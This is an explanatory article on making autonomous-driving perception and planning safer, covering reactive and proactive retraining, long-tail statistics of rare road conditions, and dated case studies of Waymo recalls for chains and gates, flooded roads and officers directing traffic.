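# Reactive and proactive safety training for autonomous driving perception

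## How a driving system sees the road, and two ways to make it safer

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may drive itself. A robotaxi's ODD might cover one city's streets at up to 70 km/h, in rain but not in snow. A United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD by geography, road type, speed limit, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic.

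A system will still sometimes fail inside its ODD. Its developer can retrain it after a failure (reactive training) or train it for a condition before it fails there (proactive training). How much either approach can help depends on which part of the software went wrong and on what a model learns from its data.

### From sensor to brake

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) divides automated driving into three stages, sensing, planning and acting. Sensing, which engineers usually call perception, turns sensor data into an estimate of what is on and around the road. Planning uses that estimate to choose what the vehicle does, and acting carries out the choice through the steering, throttle and brakes. The paper treats acting as largely a solved problem of control theory and focuses on sensing and planning as the sources of accidents.

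In an invented example, a car travels at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, along a wet street at dusk. Forty metres ahead, a woman pushing a wheeled rubbish bin steps off the kerb. Lidar measures her distance and shape by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The cameras record colour and texture, which help to tell a person from a post. Radar measures closing speed and keeps working in rain that blurs a camera image. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes much the same roles for these sensors and adds a detailed stored map as another input.

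The software first detects her by finding that a cluster of lidar points and a patch of the camera image belong to one object, and draws a box around it. Classification labels the object "pedestrian". Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into a single moving object, which here crosses the road at 1.4 metres a second. Prediction extends that track forward in time. If she starts 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane, she will reach it in 2.9 seconds, and the car will reach the same point at the same time if it keeps its present speed.

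Planning compares possible paths and selects hard braking. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 16 metres to stop. It also travels 7 metres during half a second of computing and brake delay, so it stops after about 23 metres, with 17 metres to spare. If the software had detected her one second later, 3 metres would have remained, and a delay of a second and a half would have left none.

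Early systems gave each of these jobs to a separate program. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, at first ran one model to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) points out that modules linked in a chain often pass on only a few facts about each object, such as its position and velocity. Later modules cannot recover what earlier ones left out, and errors accumulate along the chain. However, separate modules make it easier for engineers to trace an error to one of them.

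Many perception errors do no harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, which a false alarm in a neighbouring lane may not do. The paper also separates errors that overstate a risk, such as detecting a pedestrian who isn't there, from errors that understate it, such as missing a real one. The first kind can cause needless hard braking, and the second can cause a collision.

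End-to-end models combine these stages to varying degrees. In the narrowest sense, an end-to-end model is a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that most current systems are less extreme. Many keep an internal list of objects or a map-like view from above, but developers train those parts to improve the final plan rather than for their own accuracy. This addresses a weakness of the older chain, where a perception module could score well on detection tests that had little to do with good planning.

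End-to-end training makes failures harder to locate. Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems for this reason and uses a hybrid instead. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but also outputs explicit objects and road features. A separate layer then checks each proposed path. Waymo is arguing against its competitors here, but that doesn't make its point about tracing faults less valid.

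### What a model takes from its data

Most perception models learn by supervised training. People or other software label each recording with the right answers, such as a box around every pedestrian and a colour for every traffic light. The training program runs the model on these recordings, measures its error against the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error over the whole set. Many planners learn in a similar way, with a human driver's path as the right answer.

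If people pushing bins make up one training example in 100,000, the model can fail on every one of them and the average will barely change. If the training data contains none, training can't directly correct the model's errors on them. The model may still get them right, because a person with a bin resembles other people, but the data doesn't guarantee it.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman gives the example of a system trained on data from dry days and wet days. A road that is still damp after rain falls between the two groups, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road falls far outside both. Sensor data from either road is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the model was trained on.

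Koopman therefore defines an edge case as a condition that is missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. High-visibility vests are common, but they are an edge case for a model whose developers collected no data near construction sites. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or roadworks.

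A scene can also be difficult when everything in it is familiar. If a stop sign is on a fixed pole and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop and then drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car must stay put until the worker turns the sign. Any decent data set includes people, poles and signs, but the correct action depends on how they are combined. Such combinations are part of the long tail, the very many conditions that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

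A planner that learns by imitation can also compound its own errors. According to Guan and colleagues, a small departure from the human driver's path can put the vehicle in a position that is rare in the training data, where its next error is likely to be larger. This can continue until the car leaves its route or hits something.

Test scores alone do not reveal these gaps. Developers hold back part of their data for testing, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes test sets built to span different scenarios and ODDs. But if nobody recorded a damp road, neither the training data nor the test data contains one.

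### The reactive loop

The usual remedy is to wait for a failure and then add the missing data. The industry calls this cycle a data flywheel or data engine.

Reactive training begins with an incident, such as a crash, a sudden stop, a rider's complaint, or a safety driver grabbing the wheel. Software finds many of these events. Waymo runs a program called the Critic on its driving logs to flag poor behaviour, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists event-triggered data collection from customers' cars as Tesla's approach.

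The next step is triage, in which someone works out why the system failed. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with such data, each at a different organisation. One engineering manager described going through every image on which a model had failed and asking why. The repair depends on the cause. The planning model in *DriveFoundry* (2026) generates several candidate manoeuvres and ranks them. If the right manoeuvre was missing from the candidates, engineers add training targets. If it was ranked too low, they review the ranking. If the model's facts about the scene were wrong, they review those facts.

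One recording is rarely enough for retraining, so engineers search their archives for similar ones, which requires a description they can search for. An engineer told Sandhaus and colleagues that to find serious collisions with cyclists or motorcyclists, his team searched for a person lying on the ground, since such a collision would probably end that way. If the archive holds too few examples, a company can remotely instruct its vehicles to record new ones, such as cars overtaking in tunnels.

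The new recordings then need labels. Software does much of this work now, but the manager who described triage also recalled an in-house labelling department of 600 to 700 people. With limited labelling effort, the company has to choose. *DriveFoundry* writes the ideal criterion as an expected gain:

G = E[J(new model) − J(old model)]

Here J measures driving quality, E is the expected value, and the new model results from labelling a given recording and training on it. Nobody can compute G beforehand, so the developers rank recordings by failure severity, scene coverage, disagreement between models and labelling cost.

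Retraining usually mixes the new examples with old ones, because a model trained only on the new ones can lose skills it already had. Regression tests check for this loss by running the updated model through situations the old model handled.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports how training affected three driving models. One of them, AutoVLA, was first trained open-loop, on fixed recordings that do not react to the model's choices. It was then tested closed-loop, where the model's actions affect what happens next. In those tests, open-loop training had raised its rate of collisions with pedestrians from 0.356 to 0.749 and lowered its rate of safe passage from 0.595 to 0.227. Closed-loop training afterwards reduced the collision rate to 0.123 and raised safe passage to 0.785, both better than before any of this training. A developer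 who tested only against recordings could have released the model after open-loop training had made it worse. These rates come from the paper's test scenarios and do not measure crash rates in traffic.

The last step is to release the update to the fleet. Waymo says it does this only once its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". In the United States, the update may also be a software recall, in which the company formally reports to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, that a safety defect exists and that software fixes it.

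Companies have good reasons to fix failures reactively. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on this approach, but grants that it is quick to set up, takes little engineering effort per fix and suits the way software teams already respond to incidents. The paper also accepts that an immediate patch is the right choice for an urgent hazard. Reactive training is targeted, because the team knows which failure it has to remove. Managers, regulators and journalists can also see the progress, since last month's failure no longer occurs in the test.

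### Where reactive ends and proactive begins

Reactive training changes a model in response to failures that people have already observed, while proactive training changes it to cover conditions in which nobody has yet seen it fail. Only failures of the system in question while in service on the road count here, whether or not they involve a crash.

When an update to a driving system targets conditions in which the system has already failed on the road, it is reactive for those conditions. It is proactive for any other conditions it targets, so a single update can be both.

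Restricting F to failures on the road is a choice. Under this definition, a developer who searches a simulator for situations that defeat the model and then retrains on them is working proactively, because the purpose of proactive work is to find failures before anyone is in danger. Sandhaus and colleagues instead list crashes in simulation under reactive discovery. Training on artificial data can be reactive or proactive. *CorrectAD* (2025) generates new training video to match cases in which a planner has failed. If those cases come from the road, the training is reactive, even if all the new video is synthetic.

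Whether retraining on a near miss, an event that almost became a collision, is reactive or proactive depends on who erred. Suppose the car approaching the woman with her bin brakes late and stops a few inches short of her. The system failed and luck prevented the injury, so retraining on the event is reactive even though it comes before any crash. Now suppose another driver runs a red light and the system avoids him cleanly. The system has not failed, so training on harder versions of that encounter, with less room or a wetter road, is proactive.

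F records only the failures of a company's own system, so another company's crash lies outside it. If company B retrains after a crash of company A's robotaxi, B is acting proactively, although the industry as a whole is reacting. B will seldom have much data from the crash. Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees worked mostly with their own companies' data, and none reported using outside safety-critical data to design a vehicle. Companies keep such recordings private partly because they reveal where a system fails. B is more likely to have a news story or a regulator's form, from which it has to reconstruct the scene.

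The hardest case is using one crash to repair a whole failure class, a group of situations in which a system fails for the same reason. Chang and colleagues define "proactive" this way. In their model, a deployed system cannot yet handle M scenarios, which fall into K groups of equal size. Each round of use brings up one scenario at random. If the system fails on it, a reactive developer removes that scenario from the list with probability p_R, while a proactive developer removes its entire group with probability p_P. Chang and colleagues assume that p_P is lower than p_R because removing a whole group is harder.

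Both developers in that model wait for a failure before they act. By the definitions above, the group repair is reactive for the scenario that occurred and proactive for its neighbours. Chang and colleagues give the example of a car that does not stop for a firetruck parked across a highway at night with its lights flashing. They break the failure into factors such as yielding to public service vehicles, caution around flashing lights and driving in low visibility. More recordings of firetrucks at night address F. Recordings of ambulances, police cars and tow trucks extend A beyond F, if the developer has grouped these vehicles correctly and tests the retrained system on vehicles left out of the retraining.

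### Failures of perception and failures of response

A perception failure, in which the system does not recognise a hazard, can look identical to a bystander to a response failure, in which the system recognises the hazard but the vehicle acts wrongly.

In the example of the woman with the bin, the car could hit the bin because of a perception failure or a response failure. In a perception failure, the log shows a single stationary object at the kerb, labelled "rubbish bin". The planner received a clear lane as input and correctly kept its speed. In a response failure, the log shows a pedestrian in the right place, moving at the right speed, on a path that crosses the car's own, but the planner passed in front of her instead of braking. To fix this, the developer has to change how the planner weighs driving through a gap against stopping, or add a rule that forbids the manoeuvre. More labelled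 pictures of people with bins would not help, because the system had already perceived her correctly.

Engineers can often tell perception errors from response errors by replaying the event with a corrected list of objects. If the planner now brakes, perception was at fault. If it still drives on, the response was wrong regardless of what perception reported, and both perception and response may need repair. The system may also locate the woman correctly but predict that she will wait at the kerb. It has then recognised a pedestrian but not a hazard, and the record should name prediction as the stage that failed. This replay does not work for a pure end-to-end network, which goes straight from pixels to steering and produces no list of objects to correct.

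## The long tail of road conditions

A developer who knows that a model fails on people pushing rubbish bins can collect more recordings of them. Whether such fixes make the system safe depends on how many other conditions would make the model fail and how often a car meets each one.

### A short list and a heavy tail

Rare dangers are manageable when there are few kinds of them. Suppose a city has twenty dangerous conditions and a car meets each of them once in a million miles. A fleet that drives ten million miles will meet each one about ten times. The developer then fixes how the car handles all twenty, and if the fixes work, the risk is gone.

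In a heavy-tailed distribution there are always more. Rank all road conditions from the most common to the rarest, and let p_i be the share of encounters that involve the i-th condition. The usual model is a power law:

p_i = i^(−β) / Z

β is a number greater than 1 that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and Z is the constant that makes them add up to 1. The tenth condition is a hundred times rarer than the first if β is 2, but only about 18 times rarer if β is 1.25. A smaller β means a heavier tail, because more of the total frequency lies far down the list.

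The share of encounters involving conditions rarer than the n-th most common shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1−β). If β is 2, a developer who has dealt with the thousand most common conditions has left out about 0.06% of encounters. If β is 1.25, the developer has left out about 15% and would have to deal with sixteen times as many conditions to halve that share.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, showed how the long tail affects testing. He compared two imaginary worlds that differ only in how many kinds of unsafe surprise a car can meet. In both worlds, the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

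| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met in a billion miles of testing | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises once the developer has repaired every kind met | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

Koopman estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, driving that far and successfully fixing a thousand of them improves safety by 1%. Doubling the distance between surprises would take about 69 billion miles of driving. Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling.

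The calculation assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If one repair removes a whole class of failures, the ceiling rises. Koopman's position paper *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) acknowledges in its abstract that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help, and claims only that a heavy tail "could" make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing inadequate.

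*What's hard about long tails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that fixing problems as they come up cannot handle a long tail at all. Its example is an insurer whose fire claims follow a power law so heavy that the expected loss is infinite, and remains infinite even if 95% of the fires are prevented. Commenters objected that real insurers cap their payouts, and that a product only has to push its failure rate below some threshold to be worth having. The first objection also applies to cars, since the harm from any one crash is limited. The author replied that the trouble usually comes from the number of unrelated rare events rather than the size of any one of them, which is also Koopman's argument. The second objection also has force, since Koopman himself writes that developers need to catch only enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable.

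It is less certain that real roads have a heavy tail of this kind. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase in his slides. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a related formula to recordings of human and automated driving from several continents, and reports that it works for rare dangerous events as well as for common ones. This is evidence about how vehicles behave in traffic, so it doesn't establish how often a car meets a kangaroo or a fallen tree.

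### Ordinary things in new combinations

Much of the list's length comes from combinations, such as a stop sign on a pole that a road worker is holding. Koopman finds similar cases near schools. A car must stay stopped while a crossing guard extends a stop paddle, but should ignore the paddle when the guard lowers it to one side. The stop sign on a school bus applies only when it is swung out. A student may also have a stop sign on a T-shirt or backpack.

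Reading the T-shirt as a traffic sign would be a perception failure, whereas driving off after correctly detecting the guard and the extended paddle would be a planning failure.

The number of possible scenes grows very quickly with the number of features used to describe them. If a scene has ten features, such as the weather and the type of junction, and each has four possible values, there are 4^10 combinations, or just over a million. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, connect this growth to the curse of dimensionality, where the data needed to cover a space often grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe it.

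Most of those million combinations are harmless. An icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian are each ordinary, and a system may handle all four together without any special work. Engineers call such a combination a corner case, and it becomes an edge case only if it has some new effect on the system. A scene that looks unremarkable to a person can also make the software fail. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) describes a test car in Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software relied on an animal's feet being on the ground. No amount of simulated driving without kangaroos would have exposed this perception failure.

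Some researchers think planning is now the harder part of the tail. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected a thousand unusual scenarios, including road closures, accidents and night driving. They used these to test models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. In one case, a model correctly wrote that the right side of its lane was closed and wrote a plan to slow down and steer slightly left, but then produced a path that went straight on at the same speed. The written plan and the chosen path disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, and when they disagreed, the written plan was usually better.

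### Waiting for the last condition

How long would a fleet have to drive before it had met everything once? The easiest case has N conditions that are all equally frequent, with each encounter bringing one of them at random. If the fleet has already met k of them, the chance that the next encounter brings a new one is (N − k)/N. The average wait for a new one is therefore N/(N − k) encounters. Adding up these waits, from the first condition to the last, gives:

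Expected encounters = N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 1,000 conditions, the bracket is about 7.485, so the fleet needs about 7,485 encounters on average. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set from random packets.

A fleet does most of its driving to meet the last hundred conditions. The first 500 conditions take about 693 encounters, and the first 900 take about 2,300, less than a third of the total. The last hundred take nearly 5,200, including 1,000 for the final one, because each encounter has only a one in a thousand chance of producing it.

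Unequal frequencies always lengthen the average wait to encounter every condition, because common conditions leave fewer encounters for the rare ones, and the set is incomplete until the rarest has appeared. If the thousand conditions follow a power law with β = 1.25, the rarest accounts for about one encounter in 21,800. The average wait for that condition alone is nearly three times the 7,485 encounters it takes to see the whole set when all frequencies are equal.

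Even these figures are optimistic for a real fleet, because a single encounter seldom provides enough data for both training and testing, and no developer knows N.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

A developer can estimate how much is missing without knowing the length of the list. The method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses only the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

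Chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / n

Here n is the number of events so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose engineers have sorted a fleet's 2,000 logged unusual events by kind, and 60 kinds contain a single event. The estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%, so about three of the next hundred unusual events should be of a kind the fleet has not logged before.

This works because if a randomly chosen event from the 2,000 had arrived last, it would have been new only if no other event of its kind was in the log. That is true of 60 of the 2,000 events.

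Unlike the failure rate, the estimate distinguishes Koopman's two worlds. In a billion miles, each fleet records about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind turns up several times, and the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises are of a kind seen only once, and the estimated chance is 99%.

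In the 2020 post, Koopman proposes a similar measure that tracks how often new edge cases turn up, counted separately for perception and planning. He warns that when new ones become very rare, the list may still be incomplete, and the developer has learned only that further searching is expensive.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how engineers categorize events. Finer categories produce more events that are seen only once, and therefore a higher estimate. The formula assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, so an estimate from Phoenix is a poor guide to Boston in January. It also assumes that events arrive independently, but many do not, as Koopman, Kane and Black point out in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019). A blizzard affects every car in the area, and Halloween brings out many pedestrians in costume on a single evening. Finally, a 3% chance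 of encountering something new doesn't indicate whether it will be harmless or fatal.

### Rare classes in real recordings

Rare objects and scenes take a lot of work to find in public driving data. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven established data sets into a collection of 423,798 images. Annotators searched all of it for 90 rare classes of object and scene, including wheelchairs, loose animals, firefighters, people on crutches and rubbish bins. They spent an average of more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in total, and the project took eight months.

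The 30 rarest classes each appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images available for training and validation, or less than 0.08%, and some appeared in fewer than 50. Only one of the eleven source data sets contained all 90 classes in its training and validation images. KITTI, a long-established research set, contained 47, and nuScenes, one of the most widely used, contained 56.

Earlier collections of unusual scenes make rare classes look more common than they are, because their makers selected the images for being unusual. Rare classes are often about ten times as frequent in CODA, one such collection, as in SearchAD, which kept every image. Ordinary data sets also contain little variety in what the car does. Wagner and colleagues estimate that driving straight ahead and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes.

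Software is not yet good at finding the rare images. Embacher and colleagues gave existing models a description of each class and had them rank the held-out test images by how well they matched it. Ranking every correct image ahead of every wrong one scores 100% on their main measure. The best model without training on the task scored 14.27%. Typical errors included returning ambulances in a search for medical staff and mistaking a dirty windscreen for fog. Many of the objects are also tiny. In the class group that includes balls, trolleys and traffic cones, the median object covered less than 28 by 28 pixels.

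SearchAD measures how rare these objects are in recordings, not how often driving systems fail on them. Several images can show the same object seconds apart, so 50 images may come from far fewer than 50 encounters. SearchAD also relies on 90 classes chosen in advance, most of which describe single objects or scenes. It has classes for construction workers and for people with sticks or crutches, but none for a worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Data on such combinations is probably even scarcer.

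### Why learning slows down

Rare conditions also make training difficult after the recordings have been collected. During training, the program uses a sample of recordings to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's internal numbers. Liu and Feng define the curse of rarity as the problem that arises when the events of interest are so rare that most of the data contains almost no information about them.

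A mathematical version of the problem divides driving data into normal events, whose contributions to the gradient average out to zero, and critical events, which make up a share ρ of the data. The program can average over everything, or it can set the contributions of normal events to zero and average what is left. Both methods give the right direction on average, but the variance of the first is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. If one event in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

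This result assumes that the typical size of an event's contribution doesn't depend on whether the event is critical. Liu and Feng consider that plausible early in training, when the model's internal numbers are still close to random. If the assumption holds, the number of recordings needed for a usable estimate grows as 1/ρ² when the program averages over all events, and as 1/ρ when it can pick out the critical ones. If one event in a million is critical, the first method needs roughly a trillion recordings and the second roughly a million.

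Critical cases are hard to identify. Liu and Feng argue that the set must include both crashes and near misses, so that training reflects successful avoidance as well as failure.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) take the argument further in *Driving The Long Tail*. Both work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), sets out the mathematics by comparing a signal with noise.

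The signal is how far training moves the model towards the right answer on a rare condition i. After T training steps it is proportional to p_i × T, because the condition turns up in a share p_i of them. The noise comes from common scenes that have more than one right answer. A driver behind a parked van may wait or pull round it, and each recording shows only one of these choices. Even a model that already rates both choices correctly gets a push one way or the other from every recording. These pushes partly cancel out, so their total grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of signal to noise is then:

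p_i × T / √(T/d) = p_i × √(T × d)

The model learns the condition reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d × p_i²). A condition that is ten times rarer therefore requires a hundred times as much training data.

The last step brings in the power law. If the model has learned every condition down to some rank, its remaining error ε is the share of encounters beyond that rank. Writing p_i in terms of ε and solving for the error gives:

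ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

With β at 1.25, the exponent is 0.25/2.5, or 0.1, so cutting the error a hundredfold takes 100^10, or 10^20, times as much data. Cutting it ten-thousandfold, from one in a hundred to one in a million, takes 10^40 times as much, which no fleet could collect. With β at 2, the exponent is 1/4, and the ten-thousandfold cut takes 10^16 times as much data, which is still out of reach.

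The proof concerns a much simpler learner than any real driving system. It assumes a network with one hidden layer that trains on one example at a time. Nine examples in ten are of a single common type with two equally likely labels. The rest follow a power law, and each has a fixed label. Those labels can be arbitrary, so learning one rare example doesn't help the network with the next. This assumption probably matters most. Training a real model on pedestrians helps it with a pedestrian pushing a bin, but the proof excludes such help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do worse than their simple one.

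They also did not measure β on the road. They point out that a value of 1.25 gives an exponent close to the small ones they cite for large language models, but this shows little more than that the explanation is possible. The figure of 10^40 is best read as illustrating how badly undirected data collection could go. The narrower conclusion is that recordings of rare conditions are worth far more than another million miles of routine driving. This agrees with Liu and Feng's conclusion and doesn't depend on the exact exponent.

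Mobileye has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its *Diagnosing the Long Tail* presented the two posts as the scientific background to the company's own alternative, which includes Meteor, a tool that looks for groups of related failures.

### What a good average leaves open

Supporters of robotaxis can reply that the cars only have to be safer than people, and Waymo says its cars already are. A sound comparison of crash rates would be a strong answer to part of the argument so far, because a crash rate includes every rare failure that has happened, as often as it happened. If robotaxis crash less often than people on the same streets, the long tail has not made them more dangerous than human drivers there. Human drivers also meet things they have never seen before, and some of them crash.

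A safety comparison between human drivers and automated systems has to count the same events for both. In 2022 Liu and Feng compared 1.9 crashes per million miles for average American drivers with 20 disengagements per million miles for a leading automated system, and concluded that the system was more than ten times less safe. A disengagement is a handover to the human driver, and most handovers would not have ended in a crash. The disengagement figure also came from reports for 2021, so it is weak evidence about today's fleets.

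Deaths are harder to compare than minor crashes because they are so rare. Liu and Feng put the human rate at about one fatal event per hundred million miles, and Waymo has driven a little over 200 million miles without a driver. At that rate, human drivers would have had about two fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have roughly a one in seven chance of having none. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper quoted in the discussion *AI vs. Human Drivers* on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, examines how many miles a convincing comparison would need.

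Even a reliable average crash rate can hide a failure that occurs every time a car meets a particular situation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Suppose that a robotaxi fleet meets such a rider once every 20 million miles and hits every one of them. Over 200 million miles, it would hit ten. Human drivers would have 380 crashes over the same distance at Liu and Feng's rate. If the robotaxis had 76, including the ten fallen riders, they would have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers. Repairing this one fault would prevent all ten of those collisions, but the total would drop only to 66, which is 83% fewer than human drivers.

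The average also depends on where the fleet has been driving. If the fleet expands to a city where fallen riders are five times as common, cars running the same software will hit 50 of them instead of ten over the same distance, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier total. Koopman, Kane and Black note that every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a storm or a holiday can trigger the same fault in many cars before the developer has a repair ready. Human drivers differ from one another, so they are less likely to make the same mistake on the same night.

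A crash total doesn't show whether perception or planning needs the repair, either.

Ordinary training also overlooks rare scenarios, because it too relies on average error. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead propose averaging the error within each scenario, across many variations of it, and training the model to reduce the worst of those averages. A system that hits every fallen rider would then score badly, however rare fallen riders are. This method can only be applied to scenarios that a person or a program has identified.

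## How long it takes for incidents to become a repair

Developers identify many dangerous scenarios only when a vehicle fails in one. In these cases, the delay before a proven repair has four parts: the time until a first event, until someone recognises a pattern, until a repair reaches the whole fleet, and until there is evidence that the repair works. Waymo's recall filings on chains and gates, flooded roads, and police officers directing traffic include enough dates to measure much of this delay.

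### Waiting for an event, then for a pattern

If a weakness causes an event once every D miles on average and the fleet drives m miles a week, the average wait for the first event is D/m weeks. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. If a fleet of that size hit a fallen motorcyclist once every 20 million miles, the first collision would come after ten weeks on average. A fleet a tenth as large would wait almost two years, and until then its developer would have no sign of the weakness.

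Individual waits vary a lot. If events arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in t weeks is e^(−tm/D). That chance is 37% after one average wait and 5% after three, so one in twenty developers with the smaller fleet would go nearly six years without a warning.

A single event can also look like bad luck. If engineers want to see three events of the same kind before they treat them as a pattern, the average wait triples, to 30 weeks for the larger fleet. They may need more than three if the events look different on the surface, as a chain across a car park entrance and a swinging gate do.

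### Two years of chains and gates

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo's filing on chains and gates, covers 1,212 vehicles. It dates the start of production for the affected software to 17 March 2022. The first collision it lists happened on 4 December 2022, almost nine months later.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 13 May 2024 and soon asked Waymo about seven collisions, the latest on 25 April. Waymo then told the agency about nine more between 28 February and 11 December 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of the 16.

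According to the filing, Waymo had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes and was working on software updates when the regulator's inquiry began. Waymo doesn't give the date when it identified the problem, so the company could have taken anywhere from days to 17 months to recognize the pattern.

The work ended with a software release on 7 November 2024, which reached the last vehicle seven weeks later, on 26 December. The last listed collision happened during those weeks, and it is unclear from the filing whether that car was running the old software or the new. The fleet was fully updated just over two years after the first listed collision.

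Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded", so some may have been perception failures and others response failures. The field for the cause of the defect contains only "not reported", so an outside reader cannot tell which of the 16 collisions were which.

### A car that detected the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. WSOC-TV (2026), citing the San Antonio Express-News, reported that Salado Creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

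This was a failure of response, so training the system to detect floods more reliably would not by itself have stopped the car.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep the fleet away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was higher. On 24 April, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The filing describes the final remedy as still in development, and in its acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing that remedy. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) still cited the flood recall as a case where the remedy was to limit where the cars drive. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that no final repair had replaced the restriction.

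The filing's chronology begins on 20 April, but WSOC-TV reported that another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in San Antonio on 4 April. Cameras in Austin also recorded Waymo cars driving onto a flooded street and stalling there, but the report doesn't say when. The same-day restriction therefore came at least 16 days after an earlier warning in the same city. Waymo may have seen the two San Antonio events as different problems, since its recall concerns only higher-speed roads.

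The affected software dates from March 2022, so the first delay could have been as long as four years. It was shorter if floods caught other cars without making the news.

### An officer hidden by traffic

Recall 26E087, which concerns officers directing traffic, followed a crash on 8 May 2026. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car-enthusiast website AutoSpies, summarises Waymo's account. Officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and the robotaxi stopped when signalled. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the robotaxi moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

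Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, adds Waymo's diagnosis that the system did not reliably keep applying an officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. It also reports that Waymo linked no other collision to this fault. The newspaper relied partly on CarScoops, which published Rivers' article, so it may not independently confirm AutoSpies' account. However, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, also describes a car that followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

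The system had read the signal correctly, so the failure again came after recognition. This case is less clear-cut than the flood, because a good estimate of the scene should include an officer whom the sensors saw a moment ago. An engineer could reasonably blame perception for losing track of the officer or planning for dropping the order. Either way, the problem was one of memory, and more labelled images of officers with raised hands would not have addressed it.

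Waymo began sending updates in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, 182 days after the crash.

| | Chains and gates (25E034) | Flooded roads (26E026) | Officers directing traffic (26E087) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest dated event | 4 December 2022 | 4 April 2026 in press reports, 20 April in the filing | 8 May 2026 |
| What the car perceived | Not stated for each collision | Water that might be too deep to cross | An officer's signal to stop |
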